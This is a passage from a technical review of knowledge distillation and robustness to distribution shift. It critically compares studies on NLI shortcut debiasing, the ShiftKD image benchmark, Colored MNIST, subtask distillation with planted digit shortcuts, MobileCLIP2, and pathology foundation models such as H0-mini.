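Kannangara and Dutta give a proof that their weights help, but it sets this case aside. They write the teacher's output on version e of an example as π + sₑ, where π is its average output over all versions and sₑ is the deviation from that average. They treat π as the sound part and sₑ as the part that comes from shortcuts. Under simplifying assumptions, the balance between the two in the student's training is

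Σ w·σ² / Σ w·c²

where σ² is the average squared size of sₑ, and c is the distance between π and the student's current output. The weights are smaller where σ² is larger, so they shrink the top of the fraction. The bottom stays the same on average if σ² and c² are unrelated. The argument is valid on those terms, but any shortcut that affects every version equally ends up in π, where it counts as sound. The assumption that σ² and c² are unrelated may also fail, because a difficult example could easily make the teacher waver and leave the student far from π.

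Du and colleagues keep the teacher's answer at full strength on hard examples, which they identify by variation in the losses of pruned models. Kannangara and Dutta reduce the teacher's influence when its answers vary between wordings. These are different kinds of variation, but difficult examples probably tend to have both, and on those examples the two methods would adjust the teacher's influence in conflicting ways. Each method improved HANS scores in its own experiments, but neither paper compares them.

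### The cost on SQuAD-v2, and the missing comparisons

The DeBERTa student's score on SQuAD-v2 fell from 70.6 to 51.4, and the Qwen student's fell from 75.5 to 48.8. The paraphrases caused these drops, since the scores with equal weights are about as low. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original dataset.

Another possibility, which they do not test, is that the student learned to answer every question, even when the passage contains no answer and the correct response is to say so. About half of the questions in SQuAD-v2's development set are of this kind, so such a student would score at most about 50 there. It could still gain on tests where most questions have answers. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happened.

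Either way, the gap is a poor summary of the results. Between SQuAD-v2 and Natural Questions, the DeBERTa student's gap shrank from 42.4 points to slightly below zero, but only 23.8 points of that change came from better answers on the shifted data. The other 19.2 came from worse answers on the familiar data.

Kannangara and Dutta say that the gap between teacher and student is much larger on shifted data than on familiar data. But neither the main text nor the appendix gives the teachers' scores on shifted data, and there is no same-size baseline. The DeBERTa teacher is also the "base" version in the main text but the "small" version in the appendix. The ordinary student's 52.3% on HANS could therefore come from a weak teacher, from the student's size or from distillation. Small BERT models trained without a teacher get about the same score.

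## Distilled image classifiers under two kinds of shift

On shifted images, distilled classifiers tend to do better than undistilled models of the same size and worse than their teachers. The most direct evidence comes from ShiftKD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that includes the same-size undistilled baseline that many distillation studies lack. The benefit depends on the kind of shift. A teacher often helps when the test images show familiar objects in a new style, but if the training images contain a shortcut, a student can learn it even from a teacher that doesn't rely on it.

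### The styles of PACS and the colors of Colored MNIST

Zhang and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into the smaller ResNet-18. They compared more than 30 methods, which differ in what the student copies, how they alter or select the training images, and which training settings they use. Three of their five datasets mainly contain diversity shift, and the other two mainly contain correlation shift.

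*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, a good example of diversity shift. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, including dogs, giraffes and guitars. Each style in turn is held out for testing, so a model might learn to recognize giraffes from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognize one in a sketch of a few black lines. OfficeHome, with 65 classes, and DomainNet use the same design.

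For correlation shift, the benchmark includes Colored MNIST, which comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Its recipe has three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another.
2. Flip a random quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time.
3. Color each digit red or green. Color goes with the label for 80% of the digits in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% in the test set.

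A model that uses only color classifies about 85% of the training digits and 10% of the test digits correctly, while one that uses only shape can reach 75% on both. In the original experiments, an ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, below the 50% expected from guessing. The other dataset with correlation shift is a version of CelebA in which the link between blond hair and gender changes.

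### Distillation recovered part of the teacher's advantage

The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, in percent, for plain distillation, in which the student learns from the labels and the teacher's outputs. The last column is calculated from the published scores:

share recovered = (distilled student − baseline) / (teacher − baseline)

| Dataset | Teacher | Same-size baseline | Distilled student | Share recovered |
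| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 82.59 | 75.99 | 81.12 | 78% |
| OfficeHome | 70.74 | 63.47 | 65.44 | 27% |
| DomainNet | 38.80 | 34.42 | 37.50 | 70% |
| CelebA | 84.74 | 83.91 | 84.55 | – |
| Colored MNIST | 11.93 | 11.01 | 12.86 | – |
| Average | 57.8 | 53.8 | 56.3 | |

On PACS, the teacher leads the baseline by 6.60 points and the distilled student leads it by 5.13, which is 78% of the teacher's advantage. On CelebA, the teacher leads by less than a point, so the percentage the student keeps would tell us little. On Colored MNIST, all three models fail.

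In ShiftKD, the distilled student scores higher than the baseline on all five datasets. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes ShiftKD as "revealing substantial degradation across the board", which is misleading if readers take it to mean that distillation does harm. Zhang and colleagues contribute to this misreading by writing that the information in a teacher's small probabilities "has the opposite effect under distribution shift", although they end by recommending distillation for small models.

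The shares in the table are rough. In a second set of runs on OfficeHome, the baseline scored 63.45, the distilled student 64.75 and the teacher 70.23, so the student recovered 19% of the gap between baseline and teacher instead of 27%. The choice of student network matters even more. Zhang and colleagues tried six small networks on PACS, and ResNet-18 gained by far the most.

| Student | Parameters | Change in PACS accuracy from distillation |
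| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 11.4 million | +5.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 million | +0.8 |
| MobileNet, large | 3.0 million | +2.2 |
| MobileNet, small | 0.9 million | +0.8 |
| WRN-40-2 | 2.3 million | −0.1 |
| WRN-16-2 | 0.7 million | −0.7 |

The other five students gained only 0.6 points on average, and the smallest network lost 7.1 points on sketches. The ResNet-18 result shows that distillation can help a lot under diversity shift, but that result does not reliably predict how much another network will gain.

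The benchmark also doesn't report these models' accuracy on familiar data. The distilled ResNet-18 may be more accurate on both familiar and shifted data, in which case it has moved along the line and gained no effective robustness.

Pretraining had a much larger effect than the teacher did. Without pretraining on ImageNet, the distilled student's average on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2%. Changing the optimizer from SGD to Adam, another standard method for updating a network's weights, lowered the average from 81.1% to 61.6%. However, a badly chosen learning rate could cause a similar drop.

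### Stronger teachers and more elaborate methods

A better teacher did not always produce a better student. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 teacher with a more powerful ResNeXt-50, the teacher's average on PACS rose from 82.6% to 83.3%, but the student's fell from 81.1% to 78.8%, with the largest loss on cartoons. The student still beat the baseline's 76.0%. On CelebA, the same change of teacher raised the student's accuracy by about a point.

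Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When they gave their smallest student a larger "base" teacher instead of a "medium" one, the gap they use to measure reliance on shortcuts rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points. They suggest that a small student lacks the capacity to follow a much larger teacher.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 more elaborate methods, most of which make the student match the teacher's internal features or the relations between examples. Two tie with plain distillation at an average of 56.3% across all five datasets, and the other 13 do worse. Three of those 13 average between 50.4% and 51.4%, which is worse than training without a teacher. These averages include Colored MNIST, where small differences are not meaningful. Without it, four of the 15 methods score higher than plain distillation, but by at most half a point.

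The choice of features the student copies seems to matter. In one experiment, the researchers added a loss term that made the student match the teacher's features at one of four depths in the network.

| What the student matched | Average accuracy on PACS |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 81.1% |
| Outputs and first layer | 75.7% |
| Outputs and second layer | 71.7% |
| Outputs and third layer | 72.3% |
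| Outputs and fourth layer | 82.1% |

Matching any of the first three layers left the student slightly or clearly worse than the baseline without a teacher. Zhang and colleagues argue that early layers respond to low-level details, which change from photographs to sketches, while the last layer contains features closer to the idea of a dog or a house. Another possible cause is the weight of the extra term, since too large a weight could stop the student from learning the task properly. Zhang and colleagues took most of these weights from the original papers, where they had been chosen for data without a shift.

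Altering the training images with AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of distortions and color changes, was somewhat more useful. It raised the distilled student's average from 56.3% to 57.3%. On PACS the student reached 83.6%, a point more than its teacher. But the benchmark has no undistilled student trained on the same altered images, so it's unclear whether distillation still helped. Adding random noise to the images cut the average to 45.0%.

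### On Colored MNIST, the teacher had learned the color too

The teacher, the baseline and the distilled student all score between 11% and 13% on Colored MNIST, barely above the 10% that a model using only color would score. The student scores 0.9 points higher than its teacher, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Because the teacher was not robust, this result is weak evidence about whether distillation preserves robustness.

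Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by training a more robust teacher with invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a model for relying on features whose link to the label differs between training sets. Colored MNIST was designed for this method. The student's accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 11.4%, and they conclude that the teacher's robustness limits the student's.

But their robust teacher scored only 26.6%, whereas a network trained by the same method reached 66.9% in the original experiments. The ordinary teacher scored 23.8% in this experiment, about twice its score in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A teacher that gets about a quarter of the answers right on a two-class task still relies on color most of the time. Testing whether a student learns from its teacher not to rely on a shortcut requires a teacher that doesn't rely on it.

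### Students learned a shortcut their teachers ignored

In subtask distillation, a small model learns only the part of a large model's abilities that its users need. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) used teachers trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The student models had to distinguish five kinds of large bird: spoonbills, flamingos, cranes, limpkins and bustards.

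The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each picture. In the pictures used for distillation, each kind of bird had its own digit, so every spoonbill had a 0 and every flamingo a 1. In the test pictures, the digits were random. The teachers had been trained on ordinary photographs, so nothing in their training linked digits to birds. The table gives test accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%.

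| Teacher → student | Teacher, with digits | Student, no digits | Student, with digits | SubDistill student, with digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 → narrower ResNet-18 | 97.2 | 90.8 | 45.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 24.0 | 58.3 |

The students in the third and fourth columns copied only the teacher's outputs. They recognized the birds about 90% of the time when the distillation pictures had no digits, but when all the pictures had digits, the student of the best teacher did hardly better than guessing.

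This can happen because the loss compares outputs only on the distillation pictures. If the teacher labels nearly every spoonbill correctly and every spoonbill has a 0 in the corner, a student can reproduce most of the teacher's answers by reading the digit. The digit can't predict how the teacher's probabilities vary from one spoonbill to the next, but when the teacher is almost always right and confident, there is little variation to learn from.

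When only half the pictures had digits, the same students scored 83.9%, 62.7% and 72.7%. These figures look better partly because half of the test pictures also had no digit.

### Copying the right internal features helped

The last column of the table shows SubDistill, a method that Chormai and colleagues had developed earlier. At four depths in the network, it looks for the directions in the teacher's internal features that matter most for telling the five birds apart. It then adds this term to the loss at each depth:

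‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

Here a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's features for a picture, and μ_S and μ_T are their averages. U contains the important directions in the teacher's features, and V rotates the student's features to line up with them. The term is small only when the student's features vary from picture to picture as the relevant part of the teacher's features does. This is harder to achieve by reading a digit than matching five output probabilities is, because the teacher's features describe the bird in much more detail.

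Another test supports this explanation. The researchers divided each picture into 16 squares, covered one square at a time or swapped the digit for another, and measured how much the student's output changed. The student that copied only the teacher's outputs relied mainly on the corner with the digit. SubDistill was the only method whose student tended to rely on the same squares as its teacher.

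Three other methods that match internal features did far worse, scoring between 24% and 62% when every picture had a digit. Two of them, attention transfer and variational information distillation, were also slightly worse than plain distillation in ShiftKD. Matching internal features is therefore not enough by itself, and success seems to depend on choosing features that matter for the task.

The numbers for SubDistill are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the weight of the extra term for every method using a validation set in which the digits were random. Developers who don't know about a shortcut can't build such a set. The researchers also didn't train a student on the labels alone. Such a student would very likely have learned to use the digits too, so the results show that distilling from a good teacher didn't prevent the problem, but they don't show that distillation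 caused it.

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied the same failure when student and teacher are equally large. Each image contained up to three clues to the label: an ordinary picture, a picture of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. These clues can be combined into seven sets, and the study trained a ResNet-18 teacher and a ResNet-18 student for all 49 pairings of a teacher's set with a student's. When both had the box, the student learned to use it and ignored the pictures, as its teacher had. A student could also learn to use clothing, which its teacher had never seen, if the clothing accompanied the box in the distillation data, so that data can add a shortcut the teacher lacks.

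Shortcuts can also come from the teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that an otherwise fair student can take on an unfair teacher's biases.

### Compared with a same-size baseline, the harm is smaller

Several studies have found that distillation harms rare groups, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists five of them. In one, *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) took teachers trained to do well on the worst group and distilled them on data that contained the shortcut. On MultiNLI, a language task, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% for the teacher to 46.2% for the student.

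The student also did worse than a model of the same size trained without a teacher, but that model had special training against shortcuts and the student did not. The comparison shows that a robust teacher is a poor substitute for such training. It does not show that a teacher makes a student less robust.

Cheng and colleagues made the fairer comparison by using the same training against shortcuts with and without a teacher. The combined text and image results showed almost no difference on shifted data, but the image results alone were less favorable to distillation. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they tried 15 combinations of teacher and student size, and the model without a teacher had the higher worst-group accuracy in 13 of them. Its average lead was about two points, and its largest, 7.5 points, was in the combination of the smallest student and the second-largest teacher.

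Those figures average over several training methods, and some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that students trail their teachers by 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 on shifted data, but that the gap between familiar and shifted data differs by 12.7 points between students and teachers. The first two differences could account for at most 12.4 points, their sum. The evidence that distillation harms image models on the worst group is therefore only suggestive, while ShiftKD's evidence that it can help with new styles is somewhat stronger.

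Lee and Lee's remedy is similar in spirit to SubDistill:

1. Copy the teacher's last layer, which turns features into answers, into the student and keep it fixed. If the student's features have a different size, add a small adapter.
2. Train an ordinary model of the student's size and note which training examples it gets wrong. These are often the ones where the shortcut fails.
3. Train the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's final features, giving extra weight to those examples.

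The student did better on the worst group than other distilled students on all four benchmarks. On Waterbirds, the extra weight alone added more than 16 points. The method can also work with unlabeled pictures from other sources, such as ImageNet, which are less likely to contain the shortcut. The researchers still needed a few examples with the shortcut marked to choose the extra weight, so the method still requires knowing what the shortcut is.

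### Students often fail to match their teachers even when they could

A student with a different design from its teacher or fewer parameters may be unable to copy the teacher exactly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) avoided this limitation by distilling networks into students of the same design and size. They measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which student and teacher give the same top answer.

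A simple student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of handwritten digits, but agreement was much lower on harder tasks. A ResNet-20 student and teacher agreed on 77% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and a ResNet-50 student and teacher agreed on 85.5% of ImageNet's test images. The ImageNet student and teacher gave different answers on the other 14.5%, even though their accuracy was similar (75.3% for the student and 74.8% for the teacher).

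Even these figures overstate how much the student copied, because two accurate models agree on many examples by both being right. Models with 95% and 75% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of examples, even if neither learned from the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

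The researchers then looked for the cause:

- More varied training images helped only slightly. In the main test of this, with five networks together as the teacher, the best method reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple flips and crops. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures of house numbers made the student worse.
- A larger student also helped little. Replacing a ResNet-20 student with a ResNet-56 raised agreement by two to three points.
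- The student did not even match its teacher on the training images. A ResNet-20 agreed with its teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

The last result points to optimization, the process of searching for good weights. A perfect solution certainly exists, because the student could have exactly the teacher's weights. To see how close the search has to start, Stanton and colleagues mixed the teacher's trained weights with random ones:

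starting weights = λ · teacher's weights + (1 − λ) · random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a worse solution and still disagreed with its teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Most students used in practice are smaller than their teachers, so they cannot start from a blend of the teacher's weights. Cheng and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent, which was to start the student with the teacher's first few layers. This reduced the average difference between teacher and student on shifted data only from 7.3 to 6.5 points.

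A student can do well without copying its teacher closely. When a single network taught a student of the same size, the student was sometimes more accurate than its teacher, and copying the teacher more closely lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of networks, closer copying tended to help. Later studies differ on how general these results are. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models.

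Stanton and colleagues measured agreement between students and teachers on familiar data, where copying should be easiest. Cheng and colleagues also measured it under shift and found that students of their largest language models agreed with their teachers less on shifted data than on familiar data. A teacher's score on shifted data is therefore a poor substitute for testing the student.

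## Small vision models distilled from robust large ones

Students often fail to copy their teachers exactly, yet some small distilled models cope well with shifted images. The best examples are MobileCLIP2, a family of vision-language models for phones, and H0-mini, which analyzes tissue slides. Both learned a large model's general-purpose features from a big, varied collection of images, whereas the students that picked up shortcuts had mostly copied a teacher's answers on a single task. It is less clear how much of MobileCLIP2's and H0-mini's robustness comes from the teacher. With deliberately altered inputs, a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student.

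### How MobileCLIP2 learns from larger models

MobileCLIP2 comes from Apple and matches pictures with text, as CLIP does. Its smallest image network has 11 million parameters. Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, describe how they enriched its training data:

1. They started from DFN-2B, about 2 billion pairs of images and captions that a filtering network had selected from 12 billion pairs on the web.
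2. A captioning model wrote five new captions for each image.
3. Two large CLIP models, the teachers, turned the images and all the captions into embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP compares. The researchers stored these with the data.
4. The student trained on the enriched data. Because the embeddings were already stored, each training step took no longer than in ordinary training.

Ordinary CLIP training treats an image's own caption as right and every other caption in the batch as wrong. The teachers give finer information. For a photograph of a beagle, they might give "my new puppy" a probability of 80%, "a dog on a lawn" 19% and "used car for sale" almost nothing. The student minimizes

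loss = (1 − λ) · ordinary CLIP loss + λ · KL(teachers' probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

where the second term averages over the two teachers and over both directions, from images to captions and from captions to images. This is Hinton and colleagues' method with the captions in the batch taking the place of classes.

In a small trial with about 12 million images, the researchers added the new captions and the teacher models separately and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

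| | Original captions | With new captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teachers | 49.9% | 54.9% |
| With teachers | 59.5% | 63.0% |

The teachers help more than the captions do. The runs with teachers also used stronger image augmentation, but that doesn't explain the gain, because stronger augmentation lowered accuracy in the runs without teachers.

### The enriched models also do better on shifted images

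Faghri and colleagues also report average accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. The first four models below are about the same size, with 86 million parameters in the image network. The last has 304 million and the same design as the teachers.

| Training data | Size | ImageNet | Shifted versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataComp-1B | Base | 73.5% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B, enriched (MobileCLIP) | Base | 76.8% | 65.6% |
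| DFN-2B | Base | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| DFN-2B, enriched (MobileCLIP2) | Base | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DFN-2B | Large | 81.4% | 68.8% |

On the shifted images, the MobileCLIP2 model scores 2.4 points below the large model and 4.1 points above the same-size baseline. The smaller size lowers the score by 6.5 points, and enrichment recovers almost two-thirds of that loss. This is a good result for a small model, although part of the gain comes from the new captions.

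Some of the improvement may go beyond what higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. The same comparison includes two more base-size models trained without teachers, one by OpenAI and one on LAION-2B. A straight line through all four unenriched base models predicts 63.1% on shifted images for the enriched DataComp model and 65.4% for the enriched DFN model. They score 2.5 and 1.0 points higher. This suggests that the enriched models have a little effective robustness, though the estimate is rough because it uses only four baselines.

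### MobileCLIP2's UrbanCars score has several possible causes

In the audit of 194 vision-language models, Sarridis and colleagues found that the six MobileCLIP2 models averaged 80.1% on the worst group in UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model. This was the highest average of any family, compared with 60.6% for the first MobileCLIP.

Distillation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the first MobileCLIP learned from teachers in the same way. Between the two versions, Apple changed the original images, the teachers, the captioning model and some of the network designs. Better images alone don't seem to explain it either, since models trained on DFN-2B without enrichment averaged 62.8%. Models trained on plain DataComp-1B averaged 62.0%, slightly more than MobileCLIP, so the older enrichment had no visible benefit on this test.

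So the gain seems to depend on something specific to the second version, perhaps the new teachers or the new captions. The teachers were trained on DFN-2B. If they score near the average for that dataset, the students are much better on this test than their teachers and cannot simply have inherited their robustness. One could separate the effects of the teachers and the captions by training the same network on DFN-2B four times, with the teachers, the new captions, both or neither, and testing each version on UrbanCars. Faghri and colleagues used this design in their trial with 12 million images, but did not test for shortcuts there.

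The advantage also disappears on CelebA, the other shortcut test, where gender is the misleading cue for hair color. MobileCLIP2 averages 78.8% on the worst group there, and the first MobileCLIP averages 84.6%. The best single model on UrbanCars, at 86.4%, is a SigLIP model trained without a teacher. MobileCLIP2's results show that a small distilled model can do well when shortcuts fail, but they are weak evidence that distillation is the reason.

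### In pathology, the shift is often a new hospital

Hospitals stain thin slices of tissue and scan them, and the colors and fine texture of the images depend on the laboratory and the scanner. A pathology model cuts each scan into thousands of tiles and turns each tile into a list of features, which other programs use for tasks such as detecting cancer. If the features reveal which hospital a tile came from, these programs can use the hospital as a shortcut.

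analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* gives an example. A model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples before.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) found that the features of all ten public pathology models it tested strongly reflect the hospital an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten. When cancer classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a tile with tiles of another class from the same hospital.

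*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 kinds of tissue from 34 hospitals and other medical centers. Its robustness index is based on the tiles whose features are most similar to those of a given tile. It compares how many of these neighbors have the same biological class but come from another hospital with how many come from the same hospital but have a different class. The index is near 1 when similarity between tiles mostly reflects biology and near 0 when it mostly reflects the hospital.

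The index describes a model's features, not its accuracy. A hospital signature in those features does no harm if the program that uses them ignores it. The risk is a correlation shift, in which the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data and that correlation later changes.

### H0-mini keeps its teacher's robustness

H0-mini has 86 million parameters and was distilled from H-optimus-0, which has 1.1 billion. In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) report that H0-mini is more robust to changes in stain and scanner than other leading models, including much larger ones.

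The student learned to match its teacher on both whole tiles and the small patches within them. In both cases, it passed its features through the last layers that the teacher had used in pretraining and learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs from those layers. This training used no diagnoses, so there were no labels that a hospital's signature could correlate with.

Phikon, an older model by some of the same researchers, is a fairly good baseline for H0-mini. It is the same size and was trained on the same set of about 6,000 public slides, but without a teacher. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report the robustness index for all three models on each of PathoROB's datasets in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

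| Dataset | H-optimus-0 (teacher) | H0-mini (student) | Phikon (no teacher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCGA | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.623 |
| Camelyon | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.011 |
| Tolkach ESCA | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.795 |
| Average | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.476 |

The student matches its teacher, and the baseline is far behind. On Camelyon, which contains lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals, Phikon's features almost completely reflect which hospital a slide came from. TCGA is an easier test for the student and the baseline because both trained on slides from it.

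Phikon had no teacher, but it also differs from H0-mini in its training method. A newer method alone would probably not have closed the gap, since the larger Phikon-v2 scores only 0.469. The comparison is some of the clearest evidence that a small model can gain robustness from a large one. The teacher was trained on a much larger collection of slides, and distillation gave the student some of the benefit of slides it was never trained on.

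### The same tissue under different stains and scanners

Filiot and Dop's team tested H0-mini on PLISM, a set of slides showing the same tissue with different stains and scanners. A robust model should give both versions of a tile similar features. In *DistillPath*, Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026) independently ran this test on several models. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction, with 1 being identical. The last column shows how often the matching tile was among the five most similar tiles in the other version of the slide.

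| Model | Parameters | Cosine similarity | Match in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H0-mini | 86 million | 0.800 | 13.5% |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 0.686 | 12.4% |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 0.744 | 9.4% |
| Midnight-12k | 1.1 billion | 0.743 | 6.0% |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 0.592 | 3.3% |
| kaiko | 22 million | 0.756 | 2.0% |
| GPFM | 303 million | 0.594 | 0.9% |

H0-mini leads on both measures and is slightly better than its teacher. Changing the stain matters more than changing the scanner. H0-mini's top five contain the right tile 79.8% of the time when only the scanner changes, but 22.4% when only the stain changes.

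High cosine similarity does not guarantee accurate retrieval. The small kaiko model has a higher cosine similarity than H-optimus-0 but finds the right tile far less often. A model that gave every tile the same features would have a perfect similarity of 1 and be useless. PLISM's overall score therefore averages cosine similarity with three retrieval accuracies, which count matches in the top ten after a change of scanner, stain, or both.

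### Students can be more consistent than their teachers

Kaspar and colleagues then used distillation to improve the kaiko model itself, keeping its size at 22 million parameters. They trained it with each of four teachers in turn, using 6,000 public slides each time. The loss had three parts. The first matched the student's features for a whole tile to the teacher's, and the second did the same for patches within the tile. The third matched the distances and angles between tiles' features, so that tiles with similar features in the teacher would also have similar features in the student.

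The researchers repeated this with a second student of the same size and design, pretrained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The table gives overall PLISM scores. Before distillation, the kaiko student scored 0.307 and the ImageNet student 0.383.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | kaiko student | ImageNet student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H0-mini | 0.540 | 0.495 | 0.543 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.526 |
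| Virchow2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| UNI2-h | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.561 |

All eight students improved a great deal. UNI2-h was by far the least consistent teacher, yet it produced the best ImageNet student and the second-best kaiko student, so those two students can't have copied their consistency from it.

The random color changes used in training might explain the improvement if they taught the student to ignore stains. But the teacher saw the same altered tiles, so the loss rewarded the student for reproducing the teacher's reaction to the colors, not for ignoring them. Alternatively, a small student may copy the main, biological part of its teacher's features and miss the finer part that varies with the stain. Kaspar and colleagues did not test either idea. They also had no student that trained for just as long without a teacher, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

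The most consistent students were not the most accurate. On seven tasks such as detecting tumors and outlining cell nuclei, the kaiko student of Virchow2 averaged 0.795, up from 0.764 before distillation and close to Virchow2's own 0.810. Yet it had the lowest PLISM score of the four kaiko students. The biggest teacher, H-optimus-0, did not help most, as its student averaged only 0.769.

### Larger pathology models do not reliably encode the hospital less

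In pathology, a model's size is a poor guide to its robustness, so the largest model available is not necessarily the best one to distill from. Among three models with about 1.1 billion parameters, the robustness index ranges from 0.622 for Prov-GigaPath to 0.811 for H-optimus-0. Virchow2, which is little more than half their size, scores 0.858.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) measured the performance, rather than the features, of twelve pathology models and two ordinary ResNets on four datasets, most of which involved detecting tumors. To create a shift, they sorted the images in each class into five clusters by similarity, trained a simple classifier on four clusters and tested it on the fifth. Compared with a random split, AUROC typically fell by about 0.07 for the larger and medium-sized pathology models, and by up to 0.36 for some older models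 and ResNets.

Performance under this shift was only weakly related to the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.22, which could be due to chance). Performance rose with size up to about 600 million parameters and then leveled off. Yajnik and colleagues also saw a slight decline beyond that point, but its uncertainty interval reaches zero. The models differ in training data and method as well as size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that choosing the biggest pathology model does not reliably give a robust one.

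The amount of training data predicts robustness better, at least on PathoROB. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the two across 20 models. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models judge tissue to be similar across different sources, and found that models trained on over 100 million tiles did about as well as models trained on far fewer. Both results could be right, because the studies use different measures and more tiles need not come from more hospitals.

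Size may matter more once developers train for robustness directly. In their 2026 study, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models to ignore differences in stains and scanners, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The models also improved on the five Dutch hospitals in Camelyon, none of which had contributed to the fine-tuning data. H0-mini and its teacher were nearly tied before fine-tuning, at 0.814 and 0.811, but afterwards H0-mini scored 0.868 and its teacher 0.917. Prov-GigaPath, which had started far behind H0-mini, also overtook it with 0.885.

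### What the successful students have in common

MobileCLIP2, H0-mini and the DistillPath students all learned from features, which describe an image in much more detail than a few class probabilities do. They also learned from millions of varied images, rather than from a single task that a shortcut could solve. The bird classifiers that copied only their teachers' outputs and learned to read digits had neither advantage.

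However, copying features from large models is not enough to make a student robust. GPFM, the least consistent model in the PLISM comparison, also learned from the features of several other pathology models. One of them was Phikon, whose features strongly reflect the hospital a slide came from. The teacher's robustness can't fully explain the student's, because GPFM's result would fit the idea that a student needs robust teachers, but the results of UNI2-h's students do not.

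Copying features may not be necessary either. An earlier study by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), used a CLIP teacher's class probabilities and widened the range of training images instead. The method, called discrete adversarial distillation, works as follows:

1. Alter a training image slightly, in the direction that most increases the teacher's error.
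2. Pass the altered image through a network that rebuilds pictures from a fixed stock of visual pieces. This turns the alteration into something closer to a natural change in appearance than to fine noise.
3. Train the student to match the teacher on these images as well as on ordinary ones.

The students became more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. The method depends on a robust teacher, because the altered images are useful only if the teacher still produces sensible outputs for them. It also combines distillation with new training images, so, as with MobileCLIP2, the teacher's contribution can't be separated from that of the new data.

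### A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

Adversarial training is the usual defense against tiny changes meant to fool a model. Each training step finds the small change to an image that most raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed image. Adversarial distillation adds a robust teacher, whose probabilities replace the plain labels.

The results depend heavily on the teacher. Adversarially trained models often show robust overfitting, in which resistance to altered test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while resistance on the training images keeps rising. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) taught a student with an earlier copy of the same network. The student overfitted less when they saved the copy at its peak and more when they saved it at the end of training. Among highly robust outside teachers,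 some prevented overfitting and others caused it.

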